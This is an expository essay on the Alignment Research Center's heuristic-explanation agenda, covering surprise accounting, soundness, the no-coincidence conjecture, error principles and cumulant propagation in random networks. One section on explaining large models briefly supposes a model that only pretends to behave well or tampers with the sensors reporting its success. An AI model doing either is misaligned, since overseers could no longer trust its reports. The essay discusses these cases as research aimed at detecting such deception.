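Suppose that a circuit with eight input bits outputs 1 on every input. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so if we treat each output as an independent fair coin toss, the probability that all of them are 1 is 2⁻²⁵⁶. We can measure surprise in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability, which gives the circuit's behaviour a surprise of 256 bits.

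Checking all 256 cases proves the fact and raises its probability to 1. Christiano and colleagues still consider this a bad explanation. We started out wondering why 256 outputs all happened to be 1, and now we wonder why 256 steps of a proof all happened to work. They therefore suggest charging for the argument too, and scoring an explanation as

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|

where φ is the fact, π is the argument, |π| is its length, and Ẽ(φ, π) is the estimated probability of φ given π. With no argument the score is −256. If each step of the exhaustive check costs one bit, the score afterwards is 0 − 256, which is no better. An argument improves the score only if it is shorter than the surprise it removes.

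They offered this only as a sketch, because not every step in an argument involves a coincidence, so length is a crude measure of how surprising the argument is.

Random sampling doesn't explain the fact either. If the circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, that can make us more confident than any heuristic argument would that it nearly always outputs 1. But we would get the same result from a circuit scrambled to hide how it works. Christiano and colleagues call this reasoning inductive, because we infer from the outputs that some cause must exist without identifying it. They are looking for deductive arguments, which work forward from the circuit's definition to its outputs.

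### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* replaces the argument's length with a count of its coincidences:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts how many times the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. Both parts are in bits, so we can add them.

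The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, which feed into two tree-shaped halves. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

We might first notice that the final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so this observation adds 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits.

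Next, we can compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Each of the eight wires that come from the inputs has a NOT gate in one half but not in the other. The remaining seven pairs of wires match. Describing these 15 coincidences takes 15 bits. They give corresponding wires a correlation of −1 at the inputs, and the correlation halves at each layer of gates because we haven't yet noticed any pattern in the ANDs and ORs. At the final gate it is −1/8, which raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to about 0.78.

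Finally, every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Stating this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, and the OR of a statement and its negation is always true.

| What we have noticed | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 256 |
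| Final gate is an OR | 0.75 | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates | 0.78 | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Pattern of ANDs and ORs | 1 | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The total falls by only 0.08 bits when we notice the NOT gates, but by 84 bits at the next step. If we had noticed the ANDs and ORs before the NOT gates, the total would have risen to 114.25 bits, because that pattern alone doesn't help us predict the output. So the total can stop falling while there is still more to find. The remaining surprise is a better guide, because after we notice the NOT gates it is still 91 bits, far too much to attribute to chance.

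Even when the remaining surprise is 0, another explanation could have a lower total surprise. The Alignment Research Center suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation. The post's circuit was made by choosing the top half at random, negating a copy of it and joining the halves with an OR gate. This fixed 23 binary choices, which matches the total of 23 bits.

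### Description length and reference classes

A reader asked how surprise accounting differs from the minimum description length principle, which selects the model of some data that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and the data described with its help. The post's author replied that the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would replace the circuit with a simpler one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. The aim of surprise accounting is to explain why the original circuit outputs TRUE on all of them.

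Both methods need a starting view of what is likely, which the author calls a reference class. In the example, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is as likely to have a NOT gate as not. The author wants to allow explanations that use different reference classes, combine several, or use subjective ones that don't correspond to any exact probabilities. He concedes that much of the accounting is still ambiguous or informal.

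The choice can change the total greatly. If each gate were equally likely to be any of four types, noticing the final OR would add 2 bits of surprise and matching the seven pairs of gates would add 14, for a total of 31 bits instead of 23. If half of all circuits consisted of a random half and its negation, the whole pattern would add 1 bit.

Even the initial 256 bits depend on the reference class. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, some natural kinds of random circuit, such as very deep layered ones, mostly give the same output whatever the input. Among those, a circuit that always outputs TRUE would carry only about one bit of surprise. None of these choices changes the circuit's true average output, so the total can't by itself measure the error of an estimate.

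### Does low surprise limit the error?

For the circuit with eight inputs, the remaining surprise limits the error. If an estimator gives each of the 256 input combinations a probability p of producing TRUE, the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/p). If this is at most 1 bit, p must be at least 0.997, so the estimate is within 0.3 percentage points of the true value. But we can calculate the remaining surprise only because we have already checked all 256 outputs, so we know that the true value is 1 and can calculate the error directly.

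When there are too many inputs to check, we can bound a rule's error rate by combining a short description with a random sample. Suppose that a rule we can write in 23 bits, in a language fixed in advance, correctly predicts the outputs for 1,000 random inputs. With 99 percent confidence, it is wrong on at most (23 ln 2 + ln 100)/1,000 of all inputs, or about 2 percent. If we had chosen the rule before seeing the sample, the bound would be about 0.5 percent. Allowing longer descriptions weakens the bound because it gives us more rules to choose from. Without the random sample, a short description guarantees nothing about the inputs we haven't checked.

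An explanation that leaves little surprise about one fact may also still leave us with poor estimates of other quantities. The 23-bit explanation fully accounts for the circuit's final output, but it would work equally well for any top half. If we had noticed nothing else about the top half, we would estimate that it outputs TRUE with frequency 1/2. If all its gates were ANDs, with no NOT gates between them, the true frequency would be 1/256.

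An argument can make an estimate exact and still increase the total surprise. In the circuit with three inputs, presuming that A and B are independent gives each of the eight cases a 30/64 chance of being 1, which leaves 7.66 bits of surprise. Accounting for their correlation gives the correct chance, 1/4, and leaves 6.49 bits. This reduces the remaining surprise by only 1.17 bits, so if we count more than 1.17 bits for noticing that A and B share an input, the total rises even though the error falls to zero.

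For rare events, this could be dangerous. Suppose that the three catastrophic conditions in ARC's example always occur together, so that the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁸, and that someone runs the system a million times without a catastrophe. Under the correct estimate, this outcome has a probability of about 37 percent, which leaves 1.44 bits of surprise. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ leaves almost none. Including the connection between the conditions would also add to the surprise of the explanation. A search for the lowest total surprise would therefore favour the wrong estimate, unless the connection also helped to explain something else we had observed, such as activity inside the network.

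### Soundness

Surprise accounting would be more useful if we knew that every striking fact had an explanation. A large amount of remaining surprise would then show that there was an explanation left to find. Christiano and colleagues express this belief as a condition on estimators, which they call soundness.

Suppose that one side gives any arguments it likes against a statement φ, and the other side then adds whichever arguments raise the estimate most. If the second side can always bring the estimate back above some fixed positive number, φ is heuristically plausible. They write this as

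inf sup Ẽ(φ) > 0

Here "sup" is the highest estimate the second side can reach, and "inf" is the lowest value the first side can force that estimate down to. An estimator is sound if every true statement is heuristically plausible.

Requiring a probability above zero can be demanding when a statement covers every whole number n from 2 upward. If the estimator gives each case a 1/n chance of failing and treats the cases as independent, the probability that none fails is 0, whereas a 1/n² chance gives 1/2. So whenever a property holds for all whole numbers, a sound estimator needs an argument that the chance of failure at n shrinks quickly as n grows.

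Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons. An estimator might never assign a statement probability 0 without a disproof, always follow the longest argument it is given, count a long list of successful cases as evidence, or permanently reserve some probability for a reason that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues are interested in soundness only for deductive estimators that have other good properties.

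They also propose a version with numbers:

inf sup Ẽ(φ) > ε × 2^(−|φ|)

where |φ| is the length of the statement in bits and ε is a small constant. Longer statements get a weaker guarantee because there are more of them. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible statements about the first 100 binary digits of a random number. One of them is true, but no argument could single it out. If the estimates are well calibrated, the expected number of true statements that violate the condition is at most ε.

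This bounds the error only very weakly. The condition allows a true statement 100 bits long to have an estimated probability of only about ε × 10⁻³⁰, even after the best available reply. The error would then be almost 1, the largest possible for a probability.

For finite problems, soundness is trivial because we can check every case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also suggest limiting the total surprise. Whatever arguments the first side makes, the second side should have a reply whose length plus the remaining surprise is less than the combined length of the statement and the first side's arguments, plus a constant. Given its layout, the circuit with eight inputs takes 45 bits to describe, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT gate could be. The 23-bit explanation is well below this, and the 256-bit exhaustive check is far above it. Christiano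 and colleagues don't think the allowance for the first side's arguments fully solves the problem of cherry-picking.

### Do striking facts usually have explanations?

Christiano and colleagues think mathematical experience supports the idea. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Below 100, the count is 13 to 11. A heuristic argument accounts for this bias, which we might not have expected. There are heuristic reasons to expect an even split when we count prime powers along with the primes. Since the square of any odd prime leaves remainder 1, the primes would have to lean slightly towards remainder 3. Mathematicians can prove a version of the bias only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

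Christiano and colleagues believe that most well-studied regularities of this kind have a heuristic explanation, and that researchers who thoroughly investigated an unexplained one would very likely explain it within months or years. They doubt that this impression comes from forgetting the failures, because mathematicians would find an inexplicable regularity very interesting. But without a formal definition of an explanation, they can't test the claim properly.

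Christiano and colleagues' best candidate for a counterexample is the consistency of strong systems of axioms. Infinitely many proofs are possible, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. The former ARC researcher who criticised the center's agenda gives the Hadamard conjecture as another awkward case. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size, with all entries +1 or −1, whose rows are at right angles to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it.

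Hilton, a co-author of ARC's 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, says that some coincidences need no explanation. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1 percent chance of occurring, we should expect about ten to occur. He applies the principle only when such coincidences happen much more often than chance predicts.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center restricts the belief to reversible circuits to make it precise enough to be true or false. A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it can be run backwards. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The surprising property, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

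There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave randomly, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of ending in n zeros too, so we expect 2ⁿ such cases. With n = 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the chance of finding none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such cases for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a fast verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a circuit given a string of advice. For every circuit with property P, some short advice makes the verifier accept, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice are at most polynomial in the circuit's size.

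ARC had first considered circuits that always output 1, but a verifier could handle those without any explanation, by trying a few random inputs. It can't easily do this for P, because when n is large, sampling is unlikely to find any of the rare inputs that violate P.

Without the 1 percent allowance, the verifier would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Few complexity theorists believe that NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked property, there is a short proof of that fact. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

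Acceptance by the verifier doesn't prove that a circuit has the property. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent structure. An output ends in n zeros only if the scrambled part does. That part has 2ⁿ relevant inputs, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing those zeros, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, and ARC expects it to accept this one on the grounds that the first n bits don't change. If so, about 63 percent of the circuits it accepts for this reason don't have the property.

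### Wide random networks

Reversible circuits suit the conjecture because a random one gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, found that wide neural networks with random, suitably scaled weights do the same exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and has an average of 0 for a standard normal input. The activation function is the function that each unit of a network applies to its total input.

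If a network's responses to two inputs have a correlation of 0 at one layer, their correlation at the next is the square of the function's average divided by the average of its square. For ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with 0, this is 1/π, or about 0.32. Responses that start out uncorrelated therefore become correlated, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. For tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetrical about 0, the average is 0, so uncorrelated responses stay uncorrelated and other correlations shrink towards 0. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU also makes its average 0, and small correlations then shrink by about 27 percent per layer.

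Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The property is that no input made up of +1s and −1s gives an output whose values are all negative. As printed, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output, so we expect one such input on average, and if the outputs are nearly independent, the chance of finding none is about 37 percent. A verifier that accepts every network with the property would then have to accept far more than 1 percent of random networks. Looking at only half of the output values would make the property rare, because we would then expect 2^(n/2) inputs to make all of those values negative.

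Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. Their analysis relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of the width. For random reversible circuits of comparable size, the dependence is exponentially small.

### Explanations that nobody has found

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that suitable advice exists. It gives no method for finding the right advice among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 bits. According to Christiano and colleagues, many decades passed between Chebyshev's observation and its heuristic explanation. Similarly, people could use the argument that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions to correct the estimate only after someone had found that argument.

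The conjecture also applies only to facts that are already surprising. An unnoticed correlation may produce no surprising observation to prompt a search, as in the example of the three catastrophic conditions. To learn by brute force that a circuit has property P, we would have to check 2²ⁿ inputs.

Comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization doesn't solve this for a large network. A trillion-fold error in a probability is only about 40 bits. If a network has a trillion parameters, we would need to know both totals extremely precisely to notice that 40 bits were missing. In the circuit example, the author knew the amount of optimization exactly because he had built the circuit himself.

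The Alignment Research Center (ARC) nevertheless relies on the idea that explanations exist. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random one, and ARC wants to explain this by the network's structure. ARC says it might lose faith in such explanations and change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

### Explaining large models

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed finding explanations automatically. Researchers would start with a general explanation that has many adjustable parameters, and adjust them to minimize total surprise while the network trains. The former ARC researcher doubts that this can work. He puts the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds at roughly 0 percent, and says his former colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20 percent.

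His greatest worry is about facts whose explanation lies outside the network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so this is a brute fact if we look only at the network. Surprise accounting can allow for this, since the Alignment Research Center accepts a lookup table, which lists facts, as an explanation if no other has lower total surprise. But if "the model behaves well when asked to" also counts as a brute fact, we can't tell from the explanation whether the model is only pretending.

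A search for explanations could also focus on the wrong things. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. Connecting them would make a better explanation, but the search could use up its compute rediscovering Newton's physics before it reached anything related to deception. He knew of no method for directing the search towards what the model itself has learned.

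Explanations that refer to goals raise a similar difficulty. We expect a shop to have food on its shelves because its staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. If we explain an AI system's success by saying that it is competent and has the goal of succeeding, we can't tell whether it did the task honestly or tampered with the sensors that report the result.

Supporters of the plan replied that training a network already involves similar choices. A language model memorizes some facts and derives others from general rules without anyone specifying which, and they hope a search for explanations could make the same choices. The critic answered that the search has a harder task, because it must reliably explain deceptive behaviour, even where that doesn't improve the model's performance or make anything simpler, without also explaining countless irrelevant details.

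The current ARC researcher who commented on the critique in 2026 says that ARC now hopes to explain everything about a purely computational system and to treat facts as brute only when they come from an unknown source of data. He argues that "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about the data, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts wouldn't start from the second. The estimator would calculate details that have no short explanation, becoming more accurate with more computing time. He thinks ARC therefore doesn't need to decide which parts of a network's computation deserve an explanation, although it would still have to choose which facts about the data to model.

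The reply postpones the problem of real-world data. Another ARC researcher had already conceded that any realistic application to AI safety would face this problem, since any model that poses a real risk will have learned from such data. ARC still lists a way to handle real-world inputs as a separate requirement of its plan.

The newer plan is also easier to test. The current researcher gives the example of a model that plays chess against a particular opponent. ARC should be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces the model's chance of winning, and do so more accurately than by playing out a set of games. This would directly test the accuracy of an estimate, which a low surprise score does not.

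## Requiring errors that the estimator cannot predict

If nobody can bound an estimator's errors, we might at least require that the errors follow no pattern the estimator could have corrected. Conditional expectations in probability theory satisfy this requirement automatically. In a 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried to impose a similar requirement on heuristic estimators, called the "principle of unpredictable errors".

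### The ordinary law

Suppose we roll a fair die and call the result Y. Our estimate of Y is the average, 3.5. If we learn that the result is even, the estimate rises to 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6. If we learn that it is odd, the estimate falls to 3. The two cases are equally likely, so the average of our later estimates is 3.5, the same as our current one. This is the law of iterated expectations. In the notation of *A Law of Iterated Expectation Primer for Causal Inference* (2026), it is E(Y) = E[E(Y | X)], where X is the information we are about to learn. We know that our estimate will change, but not in which direction. If we could predict the direction, we should already have adjusted the estimate.

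A poor forecaster can also get this average right. Someone who guesses 5 for even results and 2 for odd ones still guesses 3.5 on average. But the 5 is too high by 1 on average and the 2 is too low by 1, so we can tell from the guess which way the error probably goes. A stronger law, which Christiano and colleagues call the projection law, rules out such predictable errors. It implies that the error of a conditional expectation, multiplied by the estimate, averages 0. For the poor forecaster, the average is (−1 × 5 + 1 × 2)/2 = −1.5. Changing the guesses to 4 and 3 brings it to 0 and lowers the mean squared error from 3.67 to 2.67.

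### The same laws for heuristic estimators

The paper turns each law into a condition on G. The first condition, iterated estimation, says that for every expression Y and all sets of arguments Π and Π′ ⊆ Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the example of the twenty square roots, the estimate is 90.5 after the estimator is given a proof of the digit for √101. The estimator should then predict that its estimate will still be 90.5 once it also has the proof for √102. That later estimate is in fact 90, but the prediction should use only the arguments the estimator has already been given.

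The other condition, error orthogonality, says that for all expressions X and Y, and all sets Π and Π₁, Π₂ ⊆ Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Here G(X | Π₁) is an estimate of another quantity, X, based on some of the arguments in Π. If the result weren't 0, adding a multiple of that estimate to G(Y | Π) would give a better estimate of Y by the estimator's own standards.

The restriction on Π₁ matters. Let X be the digit for √101, and suppose that the estimate of X uses the proof of that digit but the estimate of Y, which is 90, uses no arguments. The product is then (Y − 90) × X. A high digit makes both factors larger, so the estimate of the product should be 8.25, the variance of a random digit. This does not mean that the estimate of 90 was faulty, because it was made without the proof.

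### Consistent and wrong

Both conditions compare the estimator only with itself. Suppose an estimator treats every digit it has no proof for as certain to be 9. With no arguments, it estimates the sum of the twenty digits as 180, and it predicts that its estimate will still be 180 after any number of proofs. The proof for √101 lowers the estimate to 176, and later proofs lower it further or leave it unchanged until it reaches the true sum, 78. An observer could predict that the revisions would be downward. The estimator still satisfies both conditions, because it applies the same mistaken assumption to the digits and to its own later estimates.

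Christiano and colleagues also object that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by checking whether the quantity in question is one of its own later estimates and, if so, returning its current estimate. They don't know whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also had to be linear and respect proofs. Even if the trick were ruled out, the conditions would give little help in designing an estimator. The simplest equation we can derive from them contains the estimator's own code, so we can't use them to work out what it should return for a simple sum or product.

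### Averages over a class of problems

The paper's alternative replaces the outer G with a real average. We choose a probability distribution D over problems, and call an estimator f X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0

where the average is over problems Y from D, and the predictor X is something we can calculate for each problem. If X is the constant 1, the condition says that the errors average 0. If X is f itself, it says that f is "self-accurate", which the poor forecaster was not. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is accurate for each of them.

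For problems of the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables, the estimator 3c₂ is 1-accurate and self-accurate. It isn't c₁-accurate, because its error, 2c₁, is correlated with c₁. In general, an estimator f is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to f can't lower the mean squared error. Here, adding 2c₁ to the estimate reduces that error to zero.

For a heuristic estimator, an argument becomes a program that runs on any problem in the class. Self-accuracy then requires that

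E[(Y − G(Y | Π′)) · G(Y | Π)] = 0

whenever Π′ contains all the arguments in Π. This would give refinement a form of steady improvement. Write g for the estimate from Π and g′ for the estimate from the larger set. The error of g is the error of g′ plus the revision g′ − g, and self-accuracy makes these two parts uncorrelated, so

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − g′)²] + E[(g′ − g)²]

Each added argument would therefore lower the mean squared error over the class by exactly the mean square of the revision it causes, although a particular estimate could still get worse.

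Linear regression achieves this by combining the separate estimates with the weights that give the lowest mean squared error. The result is accurate for every estimate that went into it. To find the weights, we need to know how strongly the estimates are correlated.

### Products of normal variables

The paper's first test is to estimate the average of Z₁Z₂…Zₙ, where the Z's are jointly normal with mean 0 and we know all their covariances. Christiano and colleagues chose it because it captures the main difficulty of multiplication gates in a circuit. A theorem that Leon Isserlis published in 1918 gives the exact answer. We pair up the variables in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add the results. For four variables,

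E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

where Σᵢⱼ is the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 pairings, and nobody knows an efficient way to add them all up in general.

An argument in this test is a partial sum over some set of pairings. A short argument can cover many pairings. For example, pairing the first four variables among themselves, then the next four, and so on, gives a product of brackets with three terms each. For 20 variables, five brackets cover 3⁵ = 243 pairings. Under the distribution D, the covariances between different variables are independent standard normal numbers.

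Under D, the products for any two different pairings are uncorrelated, so every partial sum is both 1-accurate and self-accurate, however many products it leaves out. But merging two partial sums causes a problem. Four variables give three products, P, Q and R. Suppose one argument gives the partial sum P + Q and another gives Q + R.

| Estimate of P + Q + R | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
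| P + Q | 1 |
| Both totals added together | 1 |
| Two thirds of both totals added together | 1/3 |

Adding the totals counts Q twice. Regression gives each total a weight of 2/3, because each covers two pairings and the totals share one. In general, the correct weights depend on the number of shared pairings.

Christiano and colleagues proved that counting the shared pairings is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". They build one set with a pairing for every assignment of true and false to the variables, and another from the seven ways of making each clause true, without requiring a variable to have the same value in different clauses. A pairing in both sets represents an assignment that gives each variable the same value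 in every clause and makes every clause true, so anyone who could count the shared pairings could count the formula's solutions.

This rules out an efficient method for finding the regression weights, unless all such counting problems are easy. It leaves open whether a more complicated way of merging the totals could be accurate, but the paper conjectures that no efficient one exists.

An approximate merge is possible in some cases. We can draw random pairings from one set, check how many belong to the other, and estimate the overlap from the result. The paper proves that this gives approximately accurate estimates, but its upper bound on the number of samples needed grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ measures how far the arguments are from duplicating each other. If two sets of a million pairings share all but one, σ is one in a million and 1/σ⁴ is 10²⁴. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights,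 might avoid the need for so many samples, but Christiano and colleagues believe the merged estimate would not necessarily stay self-accurate.

### Permanents

The other test is to estimate the permanent of an n × n matrix whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. The paper allows three arguments, the row, column and matrix estimates, which work like S_out, S_in and S₀ for Hamiltonian cycles but with n! in place of (n − 1)!. These arguments are easy to merge, but the result is unsatisfactory.

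The row and column estimates are 1-accurate and self-accurate. The matrix estimate isn't self-accurate for n above 2, and for even n it is never negative, although the permanents average 0. Regression can correct for this and merge all three. For 3 × 3 matrices, the paper's formula gives about

0.87 × (row estimate + column estimate) − 0.30 × matrix estimate

A 3 × 3 matrix with a 9 in one corner and 0 everywhere else has permanent 0. The row and column estimates are also 0, but the average entry is 1, so the matrix estimate is 3! × 1³ = 6 and the merged estimate is about −1.8. But a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent, which is easy to prove.

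A more natural way to merge the three estimates for such matrices is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix estimate, as for Hamiltonian cycles. The result is never negative when the entries aren't negative. But the method isn't self-accurate, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which its errors average 0. They could restore accuracy artificially by returning one fixed number for every matrix without negative entries and using adjusted regression weights for the rest. They reject this because the fixed number wouldn't depend on any of the three arguments.

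The sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s have an average permanent of 0.5. The row estimate also averages 0.5 and is self-accurate. The natural merge averages only 0.41, if we count its undefined value for the all-zero matrix as 0. Yet its mean squared error is 0.034, compared with 0.063 for the row estimate. The row estimate is closer by 1/9 for the four matrices with three 1s, the merge is closer by 1/2 for the two whose only 1s fill one column, and they are equally close for the other ten. Requiring accuracy would mean rejecting the merge and accepting the row estimate, although the merge has the smaller error on average.

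Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the two original conditions. They thought accuracy's greatest limitation may be that the choice of D is arbitrary, because they wanted an estimator that works from its arguments without assuming a background distribution. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had none to propose. By contrast, ARC wrote in its summary of the paper that linearity and respect for proofs had "stood the test of time".

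### What accuracy would have guaranteed

Even a fully accurate estimator can have large errors. For Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, the estimator that always returns 0 is 1-accurate and self-accurate, with a mean squared error of 13. For the product of 20 normal variables, the five brackets also meet both conditions, but they cover only 243 of the 654,729,075 pairings, so they lower the mean squared error by less than one part in two million.

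If an estimator is self-accurate and we know the mean square of the true answers, we can calculate the mean squared error by subtracting the mean square of the estimates. This works for normal products because the mean square of a partial sum under D is the number of pairings in it. The resulting bound is average-case and depends on what we know about D. Without that knowledge, we can't determine the size of the errors from a lack of bias alone.

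### Could an estimator calculate its own error bar?

An estimator that can estimate Y can also try to estimate Y². If g is its current estimate of Y, linearity gives

G((Y − g)² | Π) = G(Y² | Π) − g²

This has the same form as the "subjective covariance" in the 2024 paper, with both quantities set to Y. Its square root would be a self-estimated error bar.

Squaring the sum Y of twenty digits produces 20 squares, which average 28.5, and 380 products of digits in different positions. If we presume that the digits are independent, each product averages 4.5² = 20.25, and the estimate of Y² is 8,265. Subtracting the square of the estimated sum, 90², leaves 165, and the square root of that gives an error bar of about 12.8. The actual error was 12, so the error bar looks reasonable here.

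But all 380 products depend on the presumption of independence. If every pair of digits had a correlation of 0.1, the best estimate of the sum would still be 90, but the expected squared error would be 478.5 and the error bar 21.9. An estimator that didn't account for the correlation would still give an error bar of 12.8.

The effect grows with the number of terms. ARC presumes that values of the Liouville function for different numbers are uncorrelated and average 0. For the average over the first 2³⁰ whole numbers, this gives an error bar of about 0.00003. If every pair of values instead had a correlation of one in a million, the error bar should be about 0.001, more than 30 times as wide. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to 0. They have not proved that the values are uncorrelated, which ARC says would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC accepts that such an estimator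 "could have terrible performance", but argues that if the presumption is false, there must be a heuristic argument that would correct it.

Such an argument would correct the error bar too, but only once someone found it. Until then, the error bar accounts for chance but not defeasibility. For normal products, D gives the five-bracket estimate an error bar of about 25,600. If all the covariances are 1, every pairing contributes 1, so the estimate is 243 and the true answer is 654,729,075. The error is more than 25,000 times the error bar. An error bar on the error bar would require estimating Y⁴, which means treating still more products as independent. An estimator that doesn't respect proofs could return a negative number for its own squared error.

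### From unpredictable errors to small ones

ARC has since adopted a target that limits the size of errors directly. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center proposed the "matching sampling principle". It considers a computation M(c, x) with a context c, which we can think of as the question, and a random input x. The principle says that, with a suitable explanation of M, some estimator G can achieve

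average over c of (G − E[M])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var(M)

in about the time it takes to run M on 1/ε² inputs. Both E[M] and Var(M) are over x. The right-hand side is the mean squared error of ordinary sampling with that many inputs. If M returns 0 or 1 and ε is 0.01, the typical error would be at most 0.005. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't formally defined, which excludes assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

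This is a conjecture about computations in general, so researchers have to establish it for one type of computation at a time. It also brings back an average over a distribution, the feature that Christiano and colleagues had found arbitrary. But the estimator now only has to keep the total error small, rather than merge arguments without any correlated error.

Permanents are again one of the test cases. For random matrices of 1s and −1s, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls the target trivial, because the products in the permanent are uncorrelated. The permanent of a 5 × 5 matrix is a sum of 120 products. Guessing 0 gives a mean squared error of 120, while sampling 12 products at random and scaling up gives 1,190. An estimator can therefore match sampling without using any information about the matrix. For random matrices of 0s and 1s, the target is much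 harder, and ARC's method still does worse than sampling.

That method multiplies in one row of the matrix at a time and simplifies the running result after each step. Since the remaining rows come from a known distribution, ARC can calculate which features of the running result are likely to matter later, and drop the others. The most important feature dropped determines the largest mean squared error that the simplification can cause. Cumulant propagation, as ARC described it in 2022, had no such measure of what truncation removes. ARC's related methods roughly match sampling on other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

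ARC also revised cumulant propagation with the new target in mind. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that only the goal of beating sampling led the researchers to the details essential for a low mean squared error.

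## A proven error rate for wide random networks

The 2022 version of cumulant propagation had no theorem about the size of its error. For the revised version, Wu and colleagues proved that the mean squared error on one class of random neural networks shrinks at a known rate as the networks get wider. Raising the cumulant order K makes it shrink faster.

### The average output of a random network

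The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The input is a list of n numbers, where n is the network's width. Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by an n × n matrix of weights to get a total input for each of its n units, then applies an activation function such as ReLU to each total. After L hidden layers, one last matrix produces n outputs. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the goal is to estimate the average of each output over all possible inputs.

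The weights are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n. This is a common starting point for training ReLU networks because it keeps the values at about the same size from layer to layer. The estimator is given all the network's weights. Most theory about wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. That would make this problem trivial, because the weights in the last matrix are as likely to be negative as positive, so each output would average 0. Wu and colleagues average over the weights only when they measure the size of the estimator's errors.

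Sampling is the baseline. With N random inputs, its mean squared error is the output variance divided by N. Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so with the depth fixed, reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes time proportional to n²/ε².

### Passing a distribution through a layer

Cumulant propagation works here as it does in a circuit. It starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and updates them one step at a time, without running any input through the network. ARC describes this as alternating between "deduction", which computes one step exactly, and "projection", which simplifies the result so that it doesn't grow exponentially.

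Multiplying by a weight matrix introduces no new error, because it only forms weighted sums. Activation functions are harder to handle, because the cumulants of ReLU(Z) depend on the whole distribution of Z.

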